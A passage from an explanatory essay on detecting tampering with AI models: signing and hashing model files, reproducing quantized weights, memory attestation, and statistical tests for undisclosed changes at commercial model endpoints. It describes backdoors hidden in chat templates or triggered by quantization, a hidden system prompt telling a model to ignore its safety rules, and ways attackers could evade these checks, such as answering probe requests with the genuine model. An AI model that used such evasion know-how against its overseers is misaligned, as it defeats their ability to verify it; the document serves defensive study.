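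Ablon and Bogart estimated that such an exploit and its vulnerability last an average of 6.9 years after discovery. About a quarter last less than 1.5 years, and another quarter last more than 9.5 years. Over a year, outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of a given stockpile. The group typically needed 22 days to turn a vulnerability into a working exploit.

The 6.9 years run from when the group finds a flaw to when the public learns of it. A programmer may have introduced the flaw long before the group found it. One group's collection may not be typical, but during those years everyone who used the software depended on a control that strangers could already defeat.

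Other researchers measure how soon attackers exploit a vulnerability after it or its fix becomes public. Google measures from the release of a fix, and Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports its figures. The Zero Day Clock, a public tracking website, measures from publication in CVE, and Resilient Cyber's *The Zero Day Clock Is Ticking* gives its yearly medians. Gerlach (2026) gives the most recent figure, from August, on the blog of the security company StackHawk. CSO Online's *Patch windows collapse as time-to-exploit accelerates* (2026) reports figures from another security company, Rapid7, which measures up to the date when CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, lists the vulnerability as exploited.

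| Series | Clock starts | Clock stops | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Fix released | First exploitation | Mean | 63 days in 2018; −1 day in 2024; about −7 days in 2025 |
| Zero Day Clock | CVE entry published | First recorded exploit | Median | 771 days in 2018; 84 days in 2021; 6 days in 2023; 4 hours in 2024 |
| Gerlach | CVE entry published | First confirmed exploitation | Mean | 2.3 years in 2018; −23 hours in 2026 |
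| Rapid7 | Vulnerability published | Listing by CISA | Median | 8.5 days in 2024; 5.0 days in 2025 |

A negative number means that attackers were already exploiting the vulnerability when the clock started.

All four series fell, but the size of the fall is doubtful. Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, objects that almost nobody was tracking exploited vulnerabilities in 2018. If people recorded attacks from those years late, the early gaps will look longer than they were. The recent figures are also distorted. Tom's Hardware's *Zero Day Clock visualizes and quantifies the effects of AI* notes that the website's sample contains only vulnerabilities known to have been exploited. The website appears to group them by year of publication, so a vulnerability from 2018 could have a gap of seven years, but one from June 2026 can so far have a gap of only a few months. Recent averages are likely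 to rise as slower attacks are added.

Patching can still help despite the negative average. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* reports that the company VulnCheck counted 884 vulnerabilities with first evidence of exploitation in 2025. Attackers had exploited almost 30% of them on or before the day their CVEs were published, up from 24% a year earlier. Resilient Cyber claims the share for 2025 was more than half, so the trackers disagree. By VulnCheck's count, prompt patching could have helped with most of the 884, but for the rest, even installing every fix on the day it came out might have been too late.

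### Protection has to outlast detection and response

The case for detection doesn't depend on every control failing. It is enough that a control holds an attacker up for a limited time. Time-based security, an approach that the consultant Winn Schwartau popularised in the late 1990s, puts this as an inequality:

P > D + R

P is how long the protection holds against an attack, D is how long the owner takes to detect the attack, and R is how long the owner then takes to stop it.

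Suppose a burglar needs 10 hours to get through a warehouse lock. The alarm goes off 6 hours after the burglar starts, and the guards take another 5 hours to arrive. Detection and response take 11 hours in total, so the burglar has an hour inside. The owner could close the gap with whichever of these is cheapest: a lock that lasts more than 11 hours, an alarm that goes off in less than 5, or guards who arrive in less than 4.

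This works only if the alarm can detect someone working on the lock. If it detects only movement inside the warehouse, its 6 hours start once the burglar has broken the lock, and the burglar then has 11 hours inside no matter how good the lock is.

Detection in computer networks often works like the indoor alarm. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises a year of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. In 2025, the median time between an intruder's entry and its detection, called dwell time, was 14 days overall and 122 days for espionage. SecurityWeek puts the overall median at 146 days in 2015 and 10 days in 2023, so detection became much faster and then slowed slightly. Some intruders have also become faster. Criminals who break in often hand their access to a second group, and the median time before they do so fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds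 in 2025 (Kutscher, 2026), which is too short for a human to respond.

P is the hardest of the three to know, because it depends on what attackers have discovered. For MD5, it fell sharply when somebody found a shortcut. An owner who overestimates P may think the inequality holds when it does not.

Late detection can still be useful. If an altered medical assistant gives bad advice every day, catching it after a month prevents the harm it would have done after that. But if an intruder needs only a minute to copy a secret, the owner can learn from an alarm an hour later what was copied but can't undo the copying.

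### Detectors are controls too

A sceptic can argue that detectors are security controls too, so the historical evidence that controls fail also applies to them. Researchers got past all ten detectors of adversarial examples that they tested in 2017, and Equifax's traffic monitor failed for months. Kutscher describes spies who stay on routers and similar devices because standard detection software usually doesn't cover them. In some cases, intruders using malware called BRICKSTORM stayed for nearly 400 days. Organisations commonly keep logs for only 90 days, so by the time anyone noticed, the record of how the intruders got in was gone. The selection problem applies here too, because the median dwell time of 14 days covers only intrusions that somebody noticed.

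I think the sceptic is right that detection can't simply take over where prevention fails.

However, the objection does not count against using prevention and detection together. If an owner has a preventive control and a detector, an attack succeeds unnoticed only when both fail, which can be much rarer than either failure alone. How much rarer depends on whether a single event can cause both failures.

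At MIT, the evaluators' takeover of one machine could defeat both the preventive control and the detector, because the staff kept the file dates they checked on that same machine. Stuxnet likewise altered the software that engineers would have used to find it. A detector adds most when beating the preventive control gives an attacker no power over the detector. In the hospital, the employee who can edit the system prompt should not also be able to edit the log of changes to it, and the log is safer on a machine that someone else administers.

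An independent detector is of little use if nobody maintains it. When Equifax's certificate expired, the detection time D grew from perhaps minutes to however long it took someone to renew the certificate. Owners have to budget for maintenance for as long as they rely on the detector, including storage for logs that go back further than a patient intruder's stay. They also have to decide where a detector is worth the money. Second-preimage resistance has held so well that any alarm for forged hashes would probably be false. The money would be better spent on monitoring the people and machines that decide which hash counts as correct.

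## Can hashes and signatures show that a model has been changed?

A hash and a signature can show that a model file differs from the one its developer approved. Suppose the hospital wants to check a language model that it has downloaded:

1. Before release, the developer computes a hash of every file in the model and lists the hashes in a manifest.
2. The developer signs the manifest with a private key that nobody else holds.
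3. The developer publishes the manifest and signature next to the model, along with a public key for checking the signature.
4. The hospital downloads everything and uses the public key to check the signature.
5. Just before loading the model, the hospital computes the hashes again from its own copy and compares them with the manifest. If any differ, it does not load the model.

If the hash were unsigned, an intruder who controlled the download site could put up an altered model with a new hash to match, and the comparison in step 5 would succeed. But the intruder can't sign a new manifest without the private key. Developers commonly use the hash function SHA-256, for which nobody has published even a collision, so an attacker would do better to steal the key, or to alter the model before step 1 or after step 5.

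In *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, recommends making both of those gaps as short as possible. It wants developers to sign models as early as they can, because an insider could alter a model between training and publication, and it wants users to check models immediately before loading them.

Comparing hashes shows only whether a model file has changed. A damaged download, an authorised update and a planted backdoor all cause a mismatch, and the hashes don't show which of them occurred.

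### Who signs and who checks

Until recently there was no common way to sign a model, which may consist of dozens of very large files. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, 2025). Two months later it published a standard format for the signatures (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, 2025).

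Developers can sign a model with a long-lived key or through Sigstore, a service for signing software. With Sigstore, the developer logs in to an existing account and receives a certificate that soon expires, and Sigstore records the signature in a public log. This leaves no long-lived key to steal, although someone who takes over the account can still sign as the developer. The developer can also search the log for signatures it didn't make.

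Some large companies have started signing their models. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM signs the released versions of its Granite 4.0 models, though its *Signature verification* page calls signing "an experimental feature". The OpenSSF signing software still had an "alpha" label in October 2025, on the page for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025).

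The websites where most people get models have been slower to adopt signing. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype at Google's Kaggle that signs each model automatically when its author uploads it. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that Hugging Face, the largest such site, let authors sign their changes but had no stated policy on signing. Hugging Face's *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026) explains that in June 2026 the site began to let automated systems upload models without a stored password. This makes an author's access harder to steal, but it does not sign the files.

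NVIDIA and IBM both publish commands for checking signatures, but nobody seems to have published a count of how many users run them. NVIDIA's catalogue also shows a "Signed" badge, but a user who relies on the badge has to trust the website, and the signature was supposed to make that trust unnecessary. Signing eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model only for users who check the signature and know whose to expect, although the Coalition for Secure AI claims that it eliminates the risk "completely". Google (2025) hopes that model-building software will eventually sign and verify models automatically, which would help more than persuading each user to type a command.

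### What the signature has to cover

An attacker can change an AI system's behaviour without changing the weights, so a hash of the weights alone leaves most of the system unchecked.

| Part | Usual supplier | What an alteration could do |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter | Developer, operator or a third party | Change the model's behaviour while the main weights file still matches |
| Tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces a model reads | Developer | Give the model different words from the ones the user typed |
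| Chat template, which arranges instructions and messages into one text | Developer | Add hidden instructions to every conversation |
| System prompt | Operator | Change the standing instructions |
| Tool definitions, which describe each tool to the model | Operator or tool supplier | Lead the model to use the wrong tool or send it private data |
| Serving code and configuration | Operator or software supplier | Load a different model, change how it picks words or switch off a filter |

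The chat template is easy to overlook. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) cites research on backdoors that sit entirely in the template and leave the weights unchanged.

An OpenSSF manifest can cover the weights, configuration, tokenizer and datasets with one signature. But the developer can't sign the hospital's system prompt or choice of tools, so the hospital needs a second manifest for those. It also needs to reject files that appear in neither manifest, because if an intruder adds an adapter to the model's folder, every listed file will still match.

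Even if every part of an AI system matches an approved version, the combination may never have been approved. A system prompt might be safe with the model it was written for but unsafe with a newer one. In *NovaFabric*, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) describes an AI agent as a set of separately updated parts and argues that a useful record has to capture all of them together at the moment the agent ran. Hashes also work poorly for an assistant's memory and document store, because these change legitimately every day and have no fixed approved version to compare against.

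### The file people run may not be the file the developer signed

People who run models on their own computers often use a quantized version, which stores each weight in fewer bits (say, 4 instead of 16) to save memory. Usually someone other than the developer makes this version. Quantizing changes almost every byte of the weights, so the developer's signature doesn't match the new file. The person who quantized the model can sign the new file, but that signature would be just as valid if they had added a backdoor. To confirm that the new file came from the original, someone has to repeat the quantization and check that the result is identical.

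Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded collections of such files on Hugging Face in August 2026. Of the 198 that qualified, none came with a full record of how its maker had produced the files. This result is partly due to their criteria, which required a record of the compiler and processor even though the file format has no field for either.

They then tried to rebuild eight files from four of the collections. The published information was enough for only one. Seven matched bit for bit once they supplied two missing details: how many bits each part of the model gets, and a compiler setting that affects rounding. When a computer calculates a × b + c, it can round only at the end or also after the multiplication. The difference is tiny, but it sometimes changes the numbers the software stores. With the setting fixed, two common types of processor produced identical 4-bit files from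 a recent release of the software, and quality hardly changed in the one model tested. All four collections came from the same publisher, so files from other publishers may be harder to rebuild, but the problem looks fixable.

As long as honest rebuilds of a model differ, an attacker can hide edits among the differences. Liu and Tsai estimate that about two million small, randomly placed edits could pass as honest variation in a model with 1.5 billion weights. In one test they edited only the numbers for a single word, and the model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", but their statistical checks did not flag the edits. If honest rebuilds always matched exactly, a single changed bit would have revealed the tampering.

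Rebuilding only a random sample of the file would save work, but it is a poor way to find a small change. If an attacker has altered m blocks and the verifier rebuilds a fraction f of all the blocks, the chance of catching at least one altered block is roughly

1 − (1 − f)^m

If an attacker alters ten blocks, a verifier who rebuilds 1% of the file has about a 10% chance of catching the attacker. For a 95% chance, the verifier has to rebuild about 26% of the file.

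### From the disk to memory

The check in step 5 covers only the file on disk, so it can't detect an intruder who takes over the server and alters the running copy in memory. The weights may stay in memory for weeks, and hashing the file again during that time won't help, because the file hasn't changed.

Attackers may not need control of the machine's software to change a model. Memory chips store bits as electric charges, and repeatedly reading some cells can disturb the charge in neighbouring cells and flip their bits. In a common 16-bit format, flipping a single bit can turn a weight of 0.5 into 32,768. A change that large might break the model, but researchers have shown that a few well-chosen flips can be enough for a targeted attack. Many servers have memory that corrects isolated errors, which helps against both accidental and deliberate flips.

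The operator can hash the weights in memory at regular intervals. The server may have split or converted the weights while loading them, so the operator has to compute the reference hash right after loading rather than take it from the developer's manifest. An attacker could still make a change and undo it between two checks. And if the hashing program runs on a machine the attacker controls, the attacker can make it report the expected hash, much as Stuxnet showed the engineers at Natanz normal readings.

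Hardware attestation moves part of this job to the server's processor. The manufacturer puts a secret key inside the processor. When the server starts, the processor hashes the software it loads, and it can hash the model too. The hospital sends the server a random number, and the processor signs a statement containing that number and the hashes. The random number prevents an intruder from replaying an old statement. The hospital checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with the ones it expects. These processors can also encrypt the memory that holds the model, so even the cloud company's administrators can't easily read or alter it.

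Attestation usually covers what the machine loaded when it started, so it may miss a change that an attacker makes later through a bug in the approved software. Researchers have also repeatedly found ways to read protected memory or extract secret keys from the processors that attestation relies on, and anyone who has such a key can sign false statements about what a machine is running. Even so, defeating the processor is harder than getting an administrator's password.

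### A signature does not show that a model is clean

A signature shows who approved a file. If the file already contained a backdoor when it was signed, the signature is still valid, and every later check will confirm only that users received the file that was signed. In the hypothetical 2028 case that Banerjee and Aarne describe, poisoned data was added before training, so the developer would have signed the poisoned coding agent in good faith. An attacker who gets into a company's release process can also have the company sign an altered file, as has happened with ordinary software.

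Rebuilding a model file does not expose every backdoor. Liu and Tsai cite attacks in which someone prepares a full-size model that behaves normally until a user quantizes it. The developer's signature is valid and no one has tampered with the quantization, so anyone who repeats it gets exactly the same malicious file.

### Why nobody can simply rebuild a large model

Thompson's doctored compiler posed a similar problem for ordinary software, because its source code was clean and the program was not. Wheeler's *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling (DDC)*, a doctoral dissertation from 2009, gives a way to expose such a compiler. In the simplest case, the owner has a suspect compiler that was supposedly built from its own source code:

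1. The owner compiles that source code with an independent compiler. The result has different bytes from the suspect compiler, because the two compilers translate differently, but it should behave the same way.
2. The owner uses this new compiler to compile the same source code again.
3. The owner compares the result with the suspect compiler, bit for bit.

If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, it and the compiler from step 1 follow the same source code, so they should translate any program identically, and the comparison in step 3 should match. Thompson's compiler would fail the comparison because it contained instructions that were not in the source. The independent compiler only has to be free of a trap aimed at this test, and the owner can choose it after the attacker has acted.

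Wheeler proved formally that the method works if its assumptions hold, and tried it on four compilers, including a deliberately corrupted one and GCC, a large compiler in wide use. One assumption is that compiling the same source twice gives the same result, which programmers can usually arrange. Liu and Tsai report that after a decade of work on reproducible builds, more than 96% of the packages in a version of the Debian operating system come out identical when rebuilt.

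A match shows only that the program corresponds to its source code. Somebody still has to read the source, which for a compiler is ordinary work for programmers.

The closest equivalent for an AI model would be to train it again on the same data and compare the weights. Training one of the largest models can cost tens of millions of dollars or more, so few organisations could afford this check. Most of those that could are competitors of the developer, which is unlikely to give them its data and training code.

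Randomness is another obstacle, because training usually starts from random weights and takes the data in random order. A developer can record these choices, but rounding also causes differences. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds each 0.4 to 100 in turn, it rounds back to 100 both times. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. Large training runs spread such sums over thousands of processors, and the order can vary from run to run. Engineers can force a fixed order, which usually slows training, but they also have to match the software and hardware. Otherwise two runs can end with different weights throughout even if nobody tampered with either, so a mismatch would not be evidence of tampering.

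Even much smaller computations are hard to repeat exactly. Some quantizing software uses a calibration file, which records how much each weight matters on sample text. Liu and Tsai recomputed one such file from the same model and text. None of its 186 entries matched the original, although the difference was typically only about 0.005%. When they quantized the model with the recomputed file, 141 of its 335 blocks of weights came out different.

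A perfect match after retraining would show that the model came from the stated data, but poisoned data would produce the same backdoor again. Someone would still have to do the hardest part, which is reviewing an enormous body of text in which the poison may look harmless. Rebuilding is more practical for the short steps after training. Liu and Tsai, for instance, converted one developer's released model into another file format and got exactly the file that a third party had published.

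### Provenance records and proofs of which model ran

A provenance record lists the data and code used to make a model, and any earlier model it started from. If the hospital learns that a dataset contained poison, it can search these records for the models trained on it. A signature on the record prevents others from altering it later, but doesn't make it true. The Coalition for Secure AI expects users to stop trusting a signer who makes false claims, which works only if somebody discovers the false claims. Seyedkazemi Ardebili concedes that whoever holds the signing key in his record-keeping system can sign a false record that no later check will detect.

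Most public models have little record to sign. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted 1.9 million models on Hugging Face, of which 7.1% listed their training datasets and 29.6% named the model they were based on. Over 90% of the models had never received a "like", so these figures mostly describe obscure uploads. But the developers of the best-known models rarely publish their full training data either.

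Provenance records also don't show which model produced a particular answer. In a draft proposal to the body that sets internet standards, Sharif writes that no production system signs each output to tie it to a specific model version and its training data. Such a signature would keep a provider from later denying which model it claimed to use, but a dishonest provider could run one model and sign for another.

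A cryptographic proof of inference would be stronger. The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights, which works like a hash. With each answer, it supplies a proof that those weights produced this output from this input, and the user can check the proof without seeing the weights. If an intruder had altered the weights in memory, the provider couldn't produce a valid proof. But producing one takes far more computing than running the model, so it can't yet be used routinely on large commercial models. The proof also covers only what the provider includes, so it might leave out the system prompt or a filter applied afterwards.

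Schemes that need less computation have the provider save short fingerprints of the model's intermediate calculations. A checker runs the same input through the approved weights and compares the fingerprints, allowing for small rounding differences. The checker needs a copy of the weights, so a hospital that uses a commercial model with secret weights would have to rely on an auditor who gets access from the provider.

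## Can users tell when the model behind a service has changed?

Users can often tell that something has changed, but usually not what changed or why. A hospital that rents a commercial model sends text to an endpoint, the network address at which a provider serves a particular model, and gets text back. The hospital has no model file to hash, so unless the provider helps, it can only compare the answers it gets now with earlier ones.

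*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this comparison as a statistical problem. A model assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt, and each request draws one answer from that distribution. The hospital collects one set of answers in January and another in June, then tests whether both could have come from the same distribution. It sets an acceptable false alarm rate, commonly 5%, and tries to get the highest detection rate with as few requests as possible.

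If the model's weights are public, the hospital can also run the published version itself and use those answers as the first set. That comparison shows whether the endpoint matches the published model. Comparing January's answers with June's shows only whether the endpoint has changed since January, so it will miss tampering that happened in December.

### Why identical requests get different answers

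Some of the variation is deliberate. The serving software picks each token (a word or word piece) partly at random, using the probabilities the model computes. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so identical requests should get identical answers.

Users often don't notice when the model behind a service has changed. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes giving the same open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

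The cause is the same rounding problem that makes it hard to get the same result from training a model twice. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests in the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers, so the probabilities shift slightly depending on how busy the server is. If two tokens are almost tied, a slight shift can change which one ranks first. Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that the batch size no longer mattered, and all 1,000 answers then matched. In a speed test on a smaller model, the best version of the rewritten code took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26, so providers have a reason not to use it.

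### Log probability tracking

Most of the information a tester would want about a model is missing from its text output. If the probability of a token falls from 61% to 55%, a user who sees only the chosen tokens needs about a thousand answers from before the change and another thousand from after it to detect the drop reliably.

Some endpoints also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the likeliest next tokens. A log probability of 0 means certainty, and −0.5 means about 61%. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use them as follows:

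1. The tester sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token of output. The endpoint returns log probabilities for the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens.
2. The tester repeats this to get a set of responses, and later collects a second set. If a token is missing from one response, the tester fills the gap with the lowest value in that response, because the true value can't be higher.
3. The tester averages each token's log probability within each set. Call the averages for token i aᵢ and bᵢ.
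4. The tester takes the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and averages these differences over all n tokens:

S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here is an invented example with two tokens and four requests a day.

| Token | Monday's responses | Average | Tuesday's responses | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.50, −0.52, −0.49, −0.49 | −0.50 | −0.60, −0.58, −0.61, −0.61 | −0.60 | 0.10 |
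| B | −1.20, −1.18, −1.21, −1.21 | −1.20 | −1.05, −1.07, −1.04, −1.04 | −1.05 | 0.15 |

S is the average of 0.10 and 0.15, which is 0.125. To judge whether that is large, the tester runs a permutation test. If the model is the same on both days, it doesn't matter which response came from which day. So the tester computes S for each of the 70 ways to divide the eight responses into two groups of four. Only the real division and the same division with the groups swapped give an S as large as 0.125. Exchanging one Monday response for a Tuesday one cuts S to about 0.06. Chance alone would therefore produce such a large S in 2 cases out of 70, or about 3%. That is below 5%, so the tester concludes that the endpoint has changed. Larger sets have too many divisions to list, so the tester tries a random selection of them.

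### How small a change can it detect?

Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, 290 versions in all. They fine-tuned some versions on 1 to 512 example conversations, either adjusting all the weights or adding a LoRA adapter. In others they set a share of the weights to zero or added random noise. They mixed their test requests with ordinary traffic so that the log probabilities would fluctuate as they do on a busy server.

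They compared the methods by area under the curve (AUC). The curve shows how the detection rate rises as the tester accepts more false alarms. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen altered model gets a higher score than an unaltered one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

Log probability tracking had an AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.878 for asking 100 multiple-choice algebra questions and comparing the scores, and 0.670 for Gao and colleagues' test. The uncertainty ranges for the first two overlap widely, so the difference between them may be due to chance. But log probability tracking is much cheaper. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, tracking log probabilities by sending the letter "x" every hour costs $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for the algebra questions and $146 for Gao and colleagues' prompts.

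Log probability tracking could reliably detect when about one weight in a thousand had been set to zero. The test using algebra questions needed about one weight in 16 to be zeroed, and Gao and colleagues' test needed half. Log probability tracking could also usually detect a single step of ordinary training. Changes made with LoRA adapters were harder for every method to detect. In the smallest model, one training step with LoRA moved the weights about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary training. This matters for tampering because adapters can change a model's behaviour with little computation.

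None of the 290 versions contained a backdoor or a new system prompt. An edited system prompt, like the ones that caused Grok's strange answers in 2025, should still affect the log probabilities, because the model processes it before the "x".

### Undisclosed changes at commercial endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues then sent "x" every hour to 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers, for more than four months. They could not use the 5% cut-off because, applied hourly, it would produce about 438 false alarms a year for an endpoint that never changes. Instead, they compared each day's responses with the previous day's and counted a change only if S was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and exceeded 1.0.

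An S of 1.0 is a big shift, in which the typical token on the list became about 2.7 times more or less probable. The change in the example above had an S of 0.125, so it would not have counted.

Even so, they found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints from seven of the ten providers. That is a little under one change per endpoint per year. All but three involved models with published weights, whose users might have expected the most stability. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints and one at xAI's 14. After one of the changes, at the provider Chutes, the endpoint returned different tokens with the same probabilities as before, so probably only the tokenizer had changed.

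The researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. So the researchers could not confirm what had happened at these endpoints, let alone whether anyone had tampered with them.

The method also needs some cooperation from providers. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, only 23% of the endpoints that responded returned log probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began refusing requests made through OpenRouter that asked GPT-4.1 models for fewer than 16 tokens, which makes each test more expensive.

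### When the endpoint returns only text

Gao and colleagues' method, model equality testing, works on any endpoint that returns text. In their main experiments, the tester sends 25 prompts and collects about ten answers to each from both the endpoint and the reference model. The test compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where their tokens match. If nothing has changed, matches should be about as common between the two sets of answers as within each set. If they are clearly rarer between the sets, the distributions differ.

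Gao and colleagues' test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across the alterations they tried, such as quantizing the model, with a 5% false alarm rate. In the summer of 2024 they tested 31 endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models, spending less than $1 on each, and found that 11 did not match the weights Meta had published. Some were further from those weights than a completely different model would have been.

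Others have had less success with this method. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that it rarely detected an 8-bit version of a smaller model, and that changing only the serving software could produce a false result. When another group tested the method, it flagged one endpoint every time because that endpoint left out the space at the start of each answer. With the space restored, the rate fell to about 21%.

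Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) propose their own method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*. They ask the endpoint each question once and ask their own copy of the model the same question 100 times. They score every answer by how far down the model's list of likely tokens its words fall, then rank the endpoint's score among the other 100. If the models are the same, the endpoint's answer is equally likely to have any rank, so over 100 questions the ranks should be spread evenly. The questions come from real conversations, which makes it harder for a dishonest provider to recognise the test and answer it with the genuine model.

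The rank test detected a hidden system prompt that told the model to ignore its safety rules 86% to 90% of the time, averaged over trials in which the share of affected answers ranged from none to all. Its detection rate for 8-bit versions of two of the three models was about 5%, no better than the false alarm rate.

Both tests generally need the published weights, though model equality testing can use an endpoint's own earlier answers instead. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that needs neither weights nor log probabilities. It uses prompts on which the model's two most likely next tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero, rounding decides between them, so the endpoint sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. Even a slight change to the model usually breaks the tie, and the endpoint then gives the same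 token every time. To find these prompts, the tester sends many short random prompts three times each and keeps those that get more than one answer. In a survey of 131 endpoints, 78% had at least one such prompt.

With five of these prompts, each sent three times per check, the AUC was 0.9. Hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. This is about the same cost per request as the $0.14 figure, which covers one request an hour instead of 15.

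Three requests are a small sample, however, and if two tokens are exactly tied, the endpoint will return the same one all three times in a quarter of cases, even though nothing has changed. The researchers dealt with this by averaging over the five prompts. When they followed 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days, they also counted only shifts that lasted at least four days, and found eight. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had started sending requests for one Mistral model to a different, newer one. The field study's clearest confirmation was therefore of an authorised change that the provider had announced.

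All of these methods work best if a change affects every answer. A provider that wants to save money might instead send one request in ten to a cheaper model. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, a paper from the company TokenRhythm, try to catch this. The tester collects 200 answers and uses the published weights to compute how surprising each one is:

z = (surprise of the answer − expected surprise) / standard deviation

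Honest providers choose different temperatures and other settings, which make all the answers somewhat more or less surprising. The method therefore first finds the temperature at which the scores balance around zero. It then counts the answers that still have a z above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than ordinary settings would produce.

On 26 endpoints that appeared to be honest, the false alarm rate was never above 6.9%. When a tenth of the answers came from another model, the detection rate was at least 69% in 13 of 16 simulated cases, but it was close to zero in one case where the other model was the previous release of the same one. Mei and colleagues also adapted the two older tests to tolerate ordinary differences in settings, and neither then detected any of the 10% substitutions in the main comparison. The company had an interest in this result, since it was comparing its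 own method with rivals it had modified, but any test that tolerates harmless differences will also miss some harmful ones.

| Method | What the tester needs | Reported cost | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking (Chauvin and colleagues) | An endpoint that returns log probabilities | $0.14 a year for one request an hour | Unknown in the field, because no provider confirmed or denied a change |
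| Model equality testing (Gao and colleagues) | Published weights or earlier answers | Under $1 per test | 5% by design; 8–14% when Zhu and colleagues ran the same model on another processor |
| Rank-based uniformity test (Zhu and colleagues) | Published weights | 100 requests, plus 10,000 answers from the tester's own copy | 5% by design; 6–9% on another processor |
| Token-efficient change detection (Chauvin and colleagues) | Prompts with nearly tied answers | $2.20 a year for hourly checks | Unknown in the field; a provider's notice confirmed one of eight changes |
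| API-TAIL (Mei and colleagues) | Published weights | Under $0.16 and 2–8 minutes of computing per test | At most 6.9% on 26 apparently honest endpoints |

A hospital that rents a model with secret weights can't use the rank test or API-TAIL. If the endpoint also doesn't return log probabilities, token-efficient change detection is the cheapest remaining method.

### What an alarm leaves open

An alarm, like a mismatched hash, doesn't show whether the cause was an upgrade, a move to new processors or an intruder. Chauvin and colleagues recommend their method as a cheap first check that prompts a closer investigation. The hospital would then ask the provider what changed and retest the assistant on medical questions. If the provider won't say, the hospital can still decide whether the new answers are good enough.

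The absence of an alarm is even weaker evidence. A dishonest provider could recognise a lone "x" as a test and answer it with the old model. A backdoor with a rare trigger is a more serious problem. Installing one by retraining will probably change the whole model slightly, and log probability tracking might detect that. But the attacker could instead alter the serving software so that only requests containing the trigger go to a doctored model, leaving every other answer, including the answer to "x", unchanged.

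### Three faults that Anthropic was slow to find

A provider has far better access to its own service than any customer, but it can still be slow to notice a problem. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three accidental faults that made its Claude models worse in August and September of that year.

The first began on 5 August, when some requests to the model Sonnet 4 started going to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long inputs. At first it affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the problem much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of the people who used Anthropic's coding tool during this period had at least one message misrouted. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September.

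The second fault began on 25 August. A wrong setting occasionally made tokens probable that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in the middle of English answers. Engineers reversed the change on 2 September.

The third came from an attempted repair. Since December 2024, Anthropic had used a workaround for an error that sometimes dropped the most probable token. In late August engineers removed it because they thought they had fixed the cause, but this exposed a deeper bug. The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next. Engineers reversed the change for one model on 4 September and for another, Opus 3, on 12 September, after noticing that users' complaints matched the bug. Anthropic did not list Opus 3 as affected in its status log, *Model output quality* (2025), until that day.

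Users had been complaining since early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their reports from the usual level of complaints and didn't investigate until late August. Its standard tests had missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The faults also overlapped and affected each platform differently. For example, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service, so customers there had little to report.

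These delays were partly due to the tests Anthropic was using. It has since developed more sensitive ones and said it would run them continuously on the live service, so a provider that tests more thoroughly might find such faults sooner. An outsider would still have struggled to detect the first fault. If a customer had sent Sonnet 4 one test request an hour in early August, when 0.8% of requests were misrouted, a day's 24 requests would have had only about an 18% chance of including a misrouted one, and a single odd response hardly changes an average. API-TAIL is meant for changes that affect only some answers, but it requires the model's weights, which Anthropic does not publish. An attacker who altered only a small share of a commercial model's answers would be just as hard for customers to detect.

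## Can anomaly detection separate tampering from normal operation?

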